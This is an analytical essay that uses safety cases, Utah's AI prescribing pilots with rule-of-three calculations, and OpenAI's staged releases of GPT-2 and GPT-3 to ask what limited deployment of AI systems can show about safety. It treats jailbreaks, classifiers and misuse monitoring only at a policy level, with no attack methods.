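# Limited deployment as a source of AI safety evidence

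## What evidence is missing, and why limited use might supply it

Limited deployment is the real use of an AI system by a restricted group, or under restricted conditions, before or instead of general release. General release makes the system available to anyone who accepts the ordinary terms of use. The restricted group often consists of people or organisations the developer has vetted, though a developer can also limit the setting or the tasks. Releasing systems in steps, and using the results of each step to decide on the next, is called iterative deployment. OpenAI has long described this as its approach.

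When a developer finishes training a powerful model, it often cannot yet show that the model is safe to release to everyone, partly because it does not know what people will do with it. Supporters of limited deployment argue that giving the model to a few real users might supply that knowledge with tolerable harm. Critics reply that a few chosen users are a poor guide to the public, and they suspect that the trial period sometimes just delays a decision. Judging between these views requires knowing which facts are missing. A good way to find out is to try to write a full argument that a model is safe and see which steps lack evidence.

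### Safety cases

In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to industries such as energy and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough. A nuclear regulator must approve a plant's safety case before licensing the plant. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition from a British defence standard, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

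Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: objective, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective defines "safe enough", for instance as a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The arguments connect the evidence to that objective, and the scope states the conditions under which the safety case holds, including who has access to the system. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing.

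*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model is poor at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let an attacker in. Its evidence is that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of vulnerability-finding exercises. The argument linking the evidence to the claim is that a model that fails the exercises is also poor at the real task, provided that the exercises and test conditions resemble the real world. The argument depends mainly on that assumption, so a critic would challenge it first. Safety engineers call such a challenge a defeater. A likely one is that an attacker would build better software around the model than the testers did, a problem that *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) also raises.

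### When the model has the capability

The example is an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. This argument is convenient because the developer needs to know very little about the users. If a model cannot find vulnerabilities, it cannot find them for a criminal, and it matters little whether ten people use it or ten million.

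The inability argument stops working once a model acquires the dangerous capability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model whose tests confirm that it could meaningfully help someone cause large-scale harm, and states that no inability case is then possible. In practice the argument fails somewhat earlier, when the developer can no longer rule out the capability, because the burden of proof is on the developer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers reached that point in 2025. Some of their new models set off early warnings, or the developers could not rule out that further testing would show a dangerous capability, so they applied stronger protections as a precaution.

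For such a model, a developer must usually rely on a safeguards argument: the system is capable, but protections around it prevent or limit misuse, which is the deliberate use of a system to cause harm. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and Weinbaum's paper trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, checks users' identities, and runs classifiers, which are separate models that flag or block suspect requests and answers. It also bans accounts and pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to answer what it should refuse. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on how many people attempt misuse, how hard they try, and how the developer responds. To complete the argument and still have a usable product, a developer needs at least five facts.

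- How often people attempt misuse. Clymer and colleagues need an expected number of attempts for their calculation and take it from the judgement of experts on the threat. Testers cannot supply the number, since they attack the system because somebody pays them to.
- How often the protections fail. A red team, a group that attacks the system on the developer's behalf, can estimate the effort needed to get through. One public competition produced over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. That is plenty of proof that protections fail under determined attack, but it gives no failure rate for ordinary traffic.
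- How often the protections block harmless users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 100,000 is dangerous and a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000. The developer then gets about a hundred false alarms for every real one. Nobody can work out that ratio without knowing the real mix of requests, and it decides whether the developer can afford to keep the classifier strict.
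- How fast the developer responds to a new attack. Clymer and Weinbaum's safety case assumes one month, a figure that the paper itself calls arbitrary.
- How often the model fails by accident, with no ill will on anyone's part. The evidence here consists of failure reports, records of a system doing something harmful or unwanted in real use, together with a count of how much use produced them.

The safety policies that AI companies publish have not filled these gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of these policies, found that no company offered proof that its protections against misuse would meet its own thresholds. None scored above 50% on that part of the review.

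### The argument in five premises

The case for filling the gaps through limited deployment runs as follows.

1. Tests before release miss some facts that matter to safety.
2. Real use reveals those facts.
3. Restricting use keeps the harm done while learning small.
4. What the developer learns from restricted use carries over to wider release.
5. The developer will act on what it learns.

The conclusion needs all five, and the evidence for them is uneven.

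The best-supported claim is that tests miss things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which language models given extra training to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. The report concludes from this that some harms surface only in deployment. That seems a little hasty, because researchers caught this fault in a study, so a better test might have caught it too. The report's medical example is stronger. Models with good benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

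Developers learn from real use only if they monitor it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a paper on sexual deepfakes made with video generators, argues that a staged release lets developers watch how real users behave, spot new patterns of misuse and improve the protections before full release. But a harmful request that slips past the classifier raises no flag, so a count of blocked requests leaves out the protections' failures. To find those failures, someone has to keep detailed records and search them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey on AI systems that act through software tools, recommends logging at least the model version, every tool call, every safety decision and every human intervention, and warns that such logs can themselves leak private data.

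Restricting use keeps harm small when the harm grows with the amount of use, as with bad advice. It is less reliable when a single successful misuse would be a catastrophe. Clymer and Weinbaum concede that a month's response time is far too slow if a jailbreak lets someone do large-scale harm within days. It also matters whether the developer can withdraw the system. A company that runs the model on its own computers can cut off access, but Goemans and colleagues note that nobody can effectively take an open-source system offline, because copies are already in circulation.

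Buhl and colleagues hold that nobody should deploy a sufficiently advanced system until an adequate safety case exists, so recommending deployment as a way to get one is circular unless the deployment is limited in scope. They allow that developers of more capable systems may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead of general release, and a trial with two hundred known users is easier to defend than a release to everyone. A limited deployment therefore needs its own smaller safety case, written beforehand, which the developer cannot skip on the grounds that the trial will provide the evidence.

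### The sampling objection

Critics who call the users unrepresentative are denying premise 4, that findings carry over to wider release. A representative sample would resemble the wider release in both its users and their uses. Vetted users are far from representative because the developer picked them for seeming unlikely to cause harm. One would therefore expect them not to attempt misuse, whether the protections are excellent or worthless.

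Clymer and colleagues point out that protections can also weaken after release because many more people are looking for ways round them, and people who mean no harm may find a jailbreak and share it with others who do. The 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues also describes inputs that are too rare to appear in any evaluation but common enough to turn up in deployment. A small trial can miss them for the same reason, but it is possible to calculate how small is too small.

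Two of the premises conflict, because a developer that chooses its users more carefully makes the trial safer but less like general release.

The objection severely undermines trial estimates of the rate of attempted misuse, but it does much less damage to measurements of the developer's response time. A company that takes three weeks to fix a hole reported by a trusted tester has still learned something about how quickly it responds. Evidence about accidental failures is somewhere in between, because trial users' reports should carry over reasonably well if later users do the same sort of work. A serious failure in a trial shows that the failure can happen, whoever the user was, but a trial without serious failures shows very little if its users were unlike later ones.

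Buhl and colleagues give developers a practical way to handle a change in who uses a model. They treat a safety case as a living document. After deployment, the developer should track indicators that bear on the case's claims. For example, if the case assumes that the model refuses harmful requests at a certain rate, the developer should compare that rate with the actual one. The developer should also decide in advance what will require an update, such as a new jailbreak or a significant enhancement of the system. The scope of the case should specify whether a change such as expanding access is covered or requires a new case. A developer that follows this advice must argue that the existing case still applies before relying on it to expand access from vetted users to the public.

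### The delay objection

The other complaint is that a limited stage may postpone a decision without informing it. This contradicts premise 5, that the developer will act on what it learns. If the company would have opened access on the same day regardless of the trial's results, the data did not affect its decision.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a company which delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. It also finds no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which compares AI safety cases with those of older industries, describes a "risk owner" who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In frontier AI, the risk owner generally also owns the product.

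The obvious remedy is to set a decision rule before the trial, stating which results will widen, hold or end access. Software engineers already do this with "canary" releases, which *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes. A new version reaches users gradually, automatic criteria determine whether the release continues, and certain signals, such as alerts about leaked data or unusual patterns of tool use, trigger a return to the old version. This works well for faults that show up quickly in a log. For rare, concealed misuse, the signal may be a single ambiguous conversation, and there is no agreed method for deciding what to do about access on that basis. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) leaves to future work how monitoring after deployment should change confidence in a safety case.

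Existing risk management standards and guidance, as described in a review of open problems by Ziosi and colleagues, call for developers to reassess the risk after adding protections. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer is supposed to add more protections, halt the deployment or recall the model. Ziosi and colleagues discuss gradual release and gated access as responses suited to different levels of risk, rather than as ways to find out what the level is. They also report that far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment, which is often where the newest systems are used first.

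The review leaves open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast, and warns that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and so may create "a false sense of safety". The same warning applies to evidence from limited deployment. Real use can supply numbers the developer knew were missing, and it sometimes reveals a failure nobody had thought of, but a completed list of five facts still covers only the harms somebody put on it.

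### Three purposes of a restricted release

Developers restrict releases for three different purposes and may mention all three in one paragraph of a press release, which causes much of the confusion about limited deployment.

The simplest reason to limit a release is to reduce harm now, because fewer people with access means fewer chances for misuse, and the developer keeps more options if something goes wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists staged release among its risk mitigation methods for this reason. It also gives gathering evidence as a purpose, since release to progressively larger groups can help find malfunctions and vulnerabilities before a model is widely available.

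The remaining purpose is to give defenders a head start. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, the people who maintain that software can use it to fix the flaws before attackers get the same tool. Clymer and colleagues mention hardening critical infrastructure this way, but they set it apart from their own argument because it makes a successful misuse less likely or less damaging through repairs to the infrastructure, rather than through protections on the model that make misuse harder to carry out.

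Success at one of these purposes does not show success at another. A preview limited to a few trusted companies may do almost no harm and yield almost no evidence about misuse, because those companies are unlikely to misuse the model. The purposes can also require different participants. The developer wants the organisations with the most important systems to repair when the aim is to give defenders a head start, but it needs a variety of users, including some it has less reason to trust, to gather evidence about misuse. Defenders could fix a thousand flaws during a preview without the developer learning how well its classifiers stop a stranger who is trying to get past them.

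## How much a small trial can prove: Utah's AI prescribing pilots

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began letting an AI system prescribe acne medicine to adults in Utah without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026) reported the approval in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an article in the trade magazine Becker's Hospital Review. The stakes are far lower than in catastrophic misuse, but the trial is unusually useful for testing the case for limited deployment. The number of patients at each stage and the score the system has to reach are both public, so anyone can calculate what a clean result would prove.

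Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such a rule for one company for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) exempts Nolla for twelve months from launch, and only for the service in the company's proposal. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm. The exemption covers only state law, and in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the app is also a medical device that needs federal permission.

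### The two pilots

A Nolla patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The system then picks from a short list of approved creams and gels. Under limits the state calls "hard stops", it must block or hand over certain patients, including minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne.

Physicians check less as the trial goes on. According to the company, as reported in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. ASCO AI in Oncology instead describes one physician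 in the first stage and a weekly sample in the last. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, for a total of about 600. The calculations below use 100 and 500.

An earlier, more modest Utah pilot began in January 2026, when a company called Doctronic started using AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor had already written, for about 190 common drugs. Patients had been emailing doctors for these renewals, and Stanford HAI describes handling the requests as unpaid work on top of a crushing administrative load. Doctronic's system checks the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle or label, looks up the prescription in a database and asks about side effects, other drugs and allergies. It is not allowed to change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled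 substance.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has larger numbers than Nolla's plan. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal before it goes out. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal after it goes out, and from then on they review 5 to 10% each month. Doctronic must file a monthly report with the number of requests its system accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision, user complaints, and a random selection of successful and unsuccessful cases. It must also report any patient harm it learns of and write a final report within 30 days of the trial's end.

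### The rule of three

Suppose that Nolla's first 100 patients come through without a single failure. How bad could the system still be?

Let *p* be the true chance of a failure for each patient. If the patients are independent of one another, the chance that *n* of them in a row have no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A large *p* makes a clean run unlikely, so one can look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

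(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

The statistical rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a trial records no failures in *n* independent uses. The 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*, or 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. This is the highest rate that remains plausible after the trial, and the true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

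It also helps to turn the question round and ask how often a trial would miss a fault that really exists.

| Patients, none with a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 fault | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% | 90% | 99% |
| 250 (Doctronic, first phase) | 1.2% | 78% | 98% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 61% | 95% |
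| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two phases) | 0.24% | 29% | 88% |

A trial of a hundred patients is enough to expose a system that often makes mistakes. If the system chose an unsuitable cream for one patient in 20, the trial would almost certainly catch the problem. It would also almost certainly reveal a broken link to the pharmacy or a questionnaire that many people misunderstand. These faults are worth finding before thousands of people use the system.

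The trial is unlikely to detect an error that affects one patient in 10,000, such as a rare drug interaction or a growth on the face that the system mistakes for a spot. Even with 500 patients, it would miss such an error 95% of the time. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error, and ruling out one in a million takes three million, which is why driverless taxi operators measure their evidence in millions of miles. John Whyte, a physician whom Fortune (2026) quotes on the Doctronic pilot, argued that even a small error rate does real harm at scale. The numbers support this, since a failure rate of 0.5% is compatible with Nolla's 500 patients without a failure and would mean 5,000 failures among a million patients.

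How much this matters depends on how bad the rare error is. The worst outcomes from acne creams are mostly mild and reversible, which is roughly why Nolla chose acne. Doctronic's list includes allergy tablets but also blood thinners and heart drugs, for which a serious error in one patient in 500 would be alarming.

The rule of three also assumes that someone notices each failure. In Nolla's first stage, two doctors check prescriptions before they reach the patient, so a lack of injuries is evidence about the system and the doctors together. The useful measurement at that stage is how often the doctors would have stopped a prescription. The state starts to learn much about the AI from a lack of injuries only in the second stage, when prescriptions go out unchecked. By the third stage, doctors miss most errors unless somebody complains. If the system made five errors in a month, none with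 visible effects, doctors reviewing a 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time.

Many Doctronic patients come back almost at once to renew a second or third drug, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so the renewals can't safely be treated as independent. Three renewals for one careful patient are weaker evidence than renewals for three different people. The software can also change during a pilot, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may be sensible, but the clean cases from before the tuning then belong to a slightly different system, and strictly speaking the count should start again. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a related worry about "scope creep" from Michelle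 Mello of Stanford. She is concerned that once a tool has won acceptance, the vendor may change it significantly with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

### What the renewal pilot found

Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. In May 2026, Utah released less clear-cut results from the first five months of live renewals. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that the data came from Doctronic's own physicians.

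The system recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

These figures show that 99.2% was a poor forecast of how often doctors would sign off on the system's work in the pilot. They do not show that the system got worse, since matching treatment plans and approving renewals are different tasks. The state learned about the poor forecast while a doctor was still checking every case, which is a fair example of limited deployment doing what its supporters promise.

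The results also show that, by a more flattering measure, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. A second physician reviewed a case only when the first had asked for more information. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, describes clinicians as "agreeing with AI recommendations as often as they agree with each other". That comparison is skewed, because the second opinion could only raise the score. A fair test would also send some approved renewals to a second physician, to see how many that physician would have held back.

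Both physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new symptom, a doctor reading the record might see nothing wrong. In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians objected more broadly that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use with real patients.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors on a published risk scale, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate". These results are what one would hope for when a doctor authorises every renewal.

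### Did the results change a decision?

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wanted the pilot stopped. In a letter of 20 April 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, it complained that it had heard of the agreement only after the fact. The state refused the next day, reasoning in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the programme already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it doesn't help decide whether to begin the second.

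The state did change the trial, though. The State of Utah slides list outside validation of the company's data, stricter requirements on health records and clearer terms on liability. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) had already discussed whether to make the pilot conditional on access to a patient's existing file. The state also dropped two drugs from the trial's list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache remedy.

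According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the whole pilot originally became eligible for the second phase after 250 prescriptions, but now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own. Under the old rule, 250 renewals spread over some 190 drugs would have averaged little more than one per drug, and uneventful renewals of allergy tablets could have helped move blood thinners into the next phase. Under the new rule, 250 renewals without a problem in one group give an upper bound of 1.2% for that group, which is still loose but more relevant than a bound for the whole pilot.

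It is hard to tell how many of these changes came from the trial's data, because the board's complaints and the first results arrived within weeks of each other and the state has not linked each change to a finding. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, so the state was at least not moving it to the next phase on a fixed schedule.

### Rules fixed in advance

Doctronic's agreement lists the quantities to measure, including the rate of agreement with physicians, but sets no passing score for any of them. The commerce department's letter requires "consistent safety" before the second phase without giving a number. The office can end the agreement at any time for any reason, though it has very little guidance on when to do so.

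Nolla's plan is much better. The company says that moving up a stage requires at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state, and that the first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Under the rules in the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, unsupervised prescribing automatically pauses, and physicians go back to checking everything.

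A hundred patients are too few for the pass mark to measure a system's accuracy precisely. If doctors would agree with the system exactly 95% of the time in the long run, it would score 95 or better on a given hundred patients only about 62% of the time. A system with a true rate of 90% would still pass about 6% of the time. Nolla also says that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations, so it entered the trial expecting to pass. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 500 on average would have about a 37% chance of meeting the ban on serious adverse events over 500 patients.

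The criteria are also somewhat ambiguous. The company refers to zero serious adverse events, while the state requires zero missed hard stops. A pregnant patient who gets past the check unharmed would count as a missed hard stop but not as an adverse event. The state also wants the evidence to cover "hundreds of cases", which is odd because the first stage has only 100 patients. "Agreement" also needs to be defined before anyone sees the data. Doctronic's agreement rate was 91% by the first physician's verdict and 97% if either physician's approval was enough, so whether it passes a 95% test depends on the definition.

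A larger gap comes after the third stage, because no published pass mark governs the decision on whether Utah should change its rules. The office says informing that decision is the main purpose of these pilots, and it reports to the legislature every year. The gates control how fast one company moves through one trial, but whether AI should prescribe acne medicine to anyone in Utah remains a matter of judgement, as does whether to widen the group of patients. Nolla's medical adviser hopes eventually to treat patients from the age of 13, and a trial that excludes everyone under 18 provides no bound on failures among those younger patients.

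Article 60 of the EU's AI Act lets developers test certain high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, on real people before putting them on the market. The developer needs an approved testing plan, and the test may last up to six months, with one possible extension of six more. Participants must give informed consent, except in some law enforcement tests, and can withdraw at any time. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. If a serious incident occurs, the developer must report it and fix the problem at once, or else suspend or end the test. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 60 applies from 2 August 2026. These conditions protect participants more systematically than Utah's contracts do. But Article 60 sets no minimum sample size or pass mark, so a developer could meet every condition and still learn very little from the test.

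### Users who want the system to fail

All the bounds so far apply to people who want the system to work. Outside testers attacked Doctronic's system and found potential weaknesses. The office responded on its status page that the guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm "to typical users". That may well be true, but it leaves out misuse, for which the rule of three can be badly wrong.

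Take an invented example, in which all the figures are illustrative. A developer gives a chatbot to a vetted group, which uses it for 300,000 sessions without one successful misuse. By the rule of three, the rate of successful misuse is at most 3 in 300,000, or 10 per million sessions. The developer then opens the system to everyone. Among the public, one session in 10,000 is hostile, and 20% of hostile sessions get through the protections. The true rate is therefore

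1/10,000 × 0.20 = 1/50,000, or 20 per million sessions.

This is twice the supposed upper bound. Over 100 million sessions it comes to 2,000 successful misuses.

The bound of 10 per million was correct for the vetted group, but it was a mistake to apply it to the public. A random sample of 300,000 public sessions would contain about 30 hostile ones, of which about 6 would succeed. The chance of seeing no successes when 6 are expected is *e*⁻⁶, or about 0.25%, so a random sample would almost certainly have exposed the problem. The trial's failure to expose it was not bad luck, because a vetted group with no hostile users would produce no successful hostile sessions however often the trial was repeated.

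Even imperfect vetting can cause this. If a few bad actors slip in, so that hostile sessions are a hundredth as common in the trial as among the public, the expected number of successes in the trial is 0.06, and the chance of none is about 94%.

Running the trial for longer does not help either. Three million clean sessions from the same blameless users would lower the bound to one per million, but the true rate after release would still be 20 per million, so the developer would grow more confident in a less accurate estimate. The same problem applies to any group that a developer has picked for good behaviour, including the vetted organisations that first received Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

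In the random sample, all the evidence about the strength of the protections comes from the 30 hostile sessions. A developer could use its effort better by paying testers to make 30 realistic attacks. It would expect the same 6 successes, without exposing anyone to the product. The 20% success rate would be approximate, because paid attackers may be better or worse than real ones. Paid attacks would also leave the share of hostile sessions unknown. If that share were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the developer should expect 20 successful misuses in 100 million sessions instead of 2,000.

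## GPT-2 and GPT-3: what OpenAI's first staged releases found

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 from 2020 cautiously, to learn how people would misuse them. Both are language models, programs that continue a piece of text, and both are now obsolete. They still matter because OpenAI's public argument for iterative deployment grew out of their releases, and because OpenAI restricted them in different ways. It let anyone download a weak version of GPT-2 but held back the strong one. With GPT-3, it let chosen customers use the strong version, but only on OpenAI's own computers.

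### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published only the smallest version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam, phishing, and abusive or fake social media posts. It expected that some other groups could reproduce the work, and hoped the delay would give researchers time to discuss the consequences before that happened. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that a few news outlets tried a demo.

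At that point OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a "staged release," in which it would publish larger and larger versions so people could study the effects of each before the next one came out. Research partners would get the bigger versions early. The table gives each version's size in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and how credible people found its text in a Cornell University survey, as OpenAI reported in November.

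| Month in 2019 | Version released (parameters) | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | none reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Releasing smaller versions of GPT-2 to the public had one advantage over a trial with vetted users, because nobody screened out the spammers. But the spammers had a smaller model than the one OpenAI was deciding whether to release. If they ignored the 355-million-parameter version because its text became incoherent after two paragraphs, that would be weak evidence of what they would do with a version that stayed coherent. OpenAI also couldn't see how people used the downloaded models, which send no logs back, and nobody could recall the copies.

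### What the partners found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell research. OpenAI described an early round in August, in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the samples, much as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

OpenAI said in August that such results made it generally more cautious about releasing language models. In November it said that the Cornell scores made it more inclined to release the full model, because the gain over the 774-million version was so small. This reasoning is somewhat suspect, because a developer that compares each model only with its own last release can approve a series of small increases without asking whether the total is acceptable. The full model scored 0.19 above the version that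 was already public, but 0.84 above the version that had been public in July. But the 774-million version could not be withdrawn by then, so the extra harm from releasing the full model did depend on the difference between the two.

The work on detection went less well. In August OpenAI estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. In November its own detector was about 95% accurate on the full model's text. At that accuracy, most alarms will be false when synthetic text is rare. If one article in 100 on a website is synthetic and a detector is right 95% of the time on both synthetic and human text, people will have written about five in six of the articles it flags. With 99.9% accuracy, that falls to about one in 11. OpenAI agreed that its detector was not good enough to use alone, but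 published both the detector and the model, partly to help other people work on detection.

A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on chosen texts. Its researchers made versions for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism, and all four could produce propaganda. Automatic detectors did badly on this text, though they could give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that it was machine-generated.

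OpenAI released the model even though readers found its text convincing, detectors fell short of what OpenAI itself had estimated was necessary, and extremists could adapt it. In August the company had said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plan, but it never said how bad a finding would have to be. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI wrote that it kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. That was a reasonable motive, but it also suggests that by the end the findings had little influence on the decision.

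None of these partner studies needed a public release either. A university can survey readers, build a detector or fine-tune a model under a private agreement, which is roughly what happened. Only evidence of how the public used GPT-2 required public access to it.

### Looking for misuse without logs

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2. OpenAI had no usage logs, so it monitored public forums. The paper sorts people who might misuse the model into three tiers: those with little skill and few resources, those able to build a malicious product, and highly skilled, well-funded groups, such as those that work for states. OpenAI found people discussing misuse but saw nobody doing it. Those people seemed to understand little about machine learning, and their interest had faded by May 2019.

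OpenAI concluded from this in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That is a reasonable description of the forums, and fairly good evidence that amateurs were not boasting about successful spam campaigns. It is much weaker evidence about the most dangerous tier, because a competent propaganda agency does not post its methods on a forum. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that such groups are hard to observe.

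The inference is weak because OpenAI could have missed many cases of misuse. If each case had a 1% chance of coming to OpenAI's attention (an invented figure), the chance that 50 separate cases would all go unnoticed would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The clean records in Utah's prescribing pilots at least came with a count of patients, and a doctor looked at each case. For GPT-2, OpenAI knew neither how much people used the model nor what fraction of misuse it would have noticed. Its other findings weaken the inference further, since misuse would go unreported when readers believed the text and detectors missed it.

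An experiment from the same year shows how that could happen. For *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, Weiss built a bot that sent 1,001 comments to a US government website about a proposed change to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The bot used GPT-2, according to the technology site Input. Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019) reports that the fakes made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the site received. The site blocked one of the bot's internet addresses, but the bot kept submitting from the others. When 108 people who had passed a test in spotting bot text tried to sort 26 of the comments into human and bot, they were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

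Weiss then disclosed the campaign and withdrew the comments, so this was research, not misuse. A lobbyist running the same campaign would have kept it secret, and reading forums would not have revealed it.

### The critics of the GPT-2 decision

In 2019, many academics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Nolan recounts that one AI publication wrote an open letter urging a full release, arguing that the model's importance outweighed its risks.

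The critics had a decent case. OpenAI said that a good sample took a few tries, that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time even on familiar topics, and that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Withholding the model could only delay access to similar ones, since by August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. The publicity may even have backfired, as Solaiman and colleagues attributed forum discussion of malicious use to the media attention that followed the announcement. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that August that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

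OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, gave the magazine a different defence. He argued that AI researchers would one day need past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was making one because few existed. On that view the GPT-2 release was a rehearsal, and it partly succeeded, because Hugging Face and the team at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington adopted similar staged releases for their own models. It also delayed a model of modest use by nine months. But a rehearsal can go smoothly whether or not there is any danger, so its success doesn't settle the argument with the critics over how dangerous GPT-2 was. The lack of observed misuse doesn't settle it either, though it fits the critics' view slightly better than OpenAI's original fears.

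### GPT-3: selected customers and an unselected public

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers. On 11 June 2020 it opened a private beta of its API, an interface through which a customer's software sends text to the model and gets a continuation back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the model: selling access would pay for research, few organisations could run so large a model, and the company could respond to misuse by changing or cutting off access.

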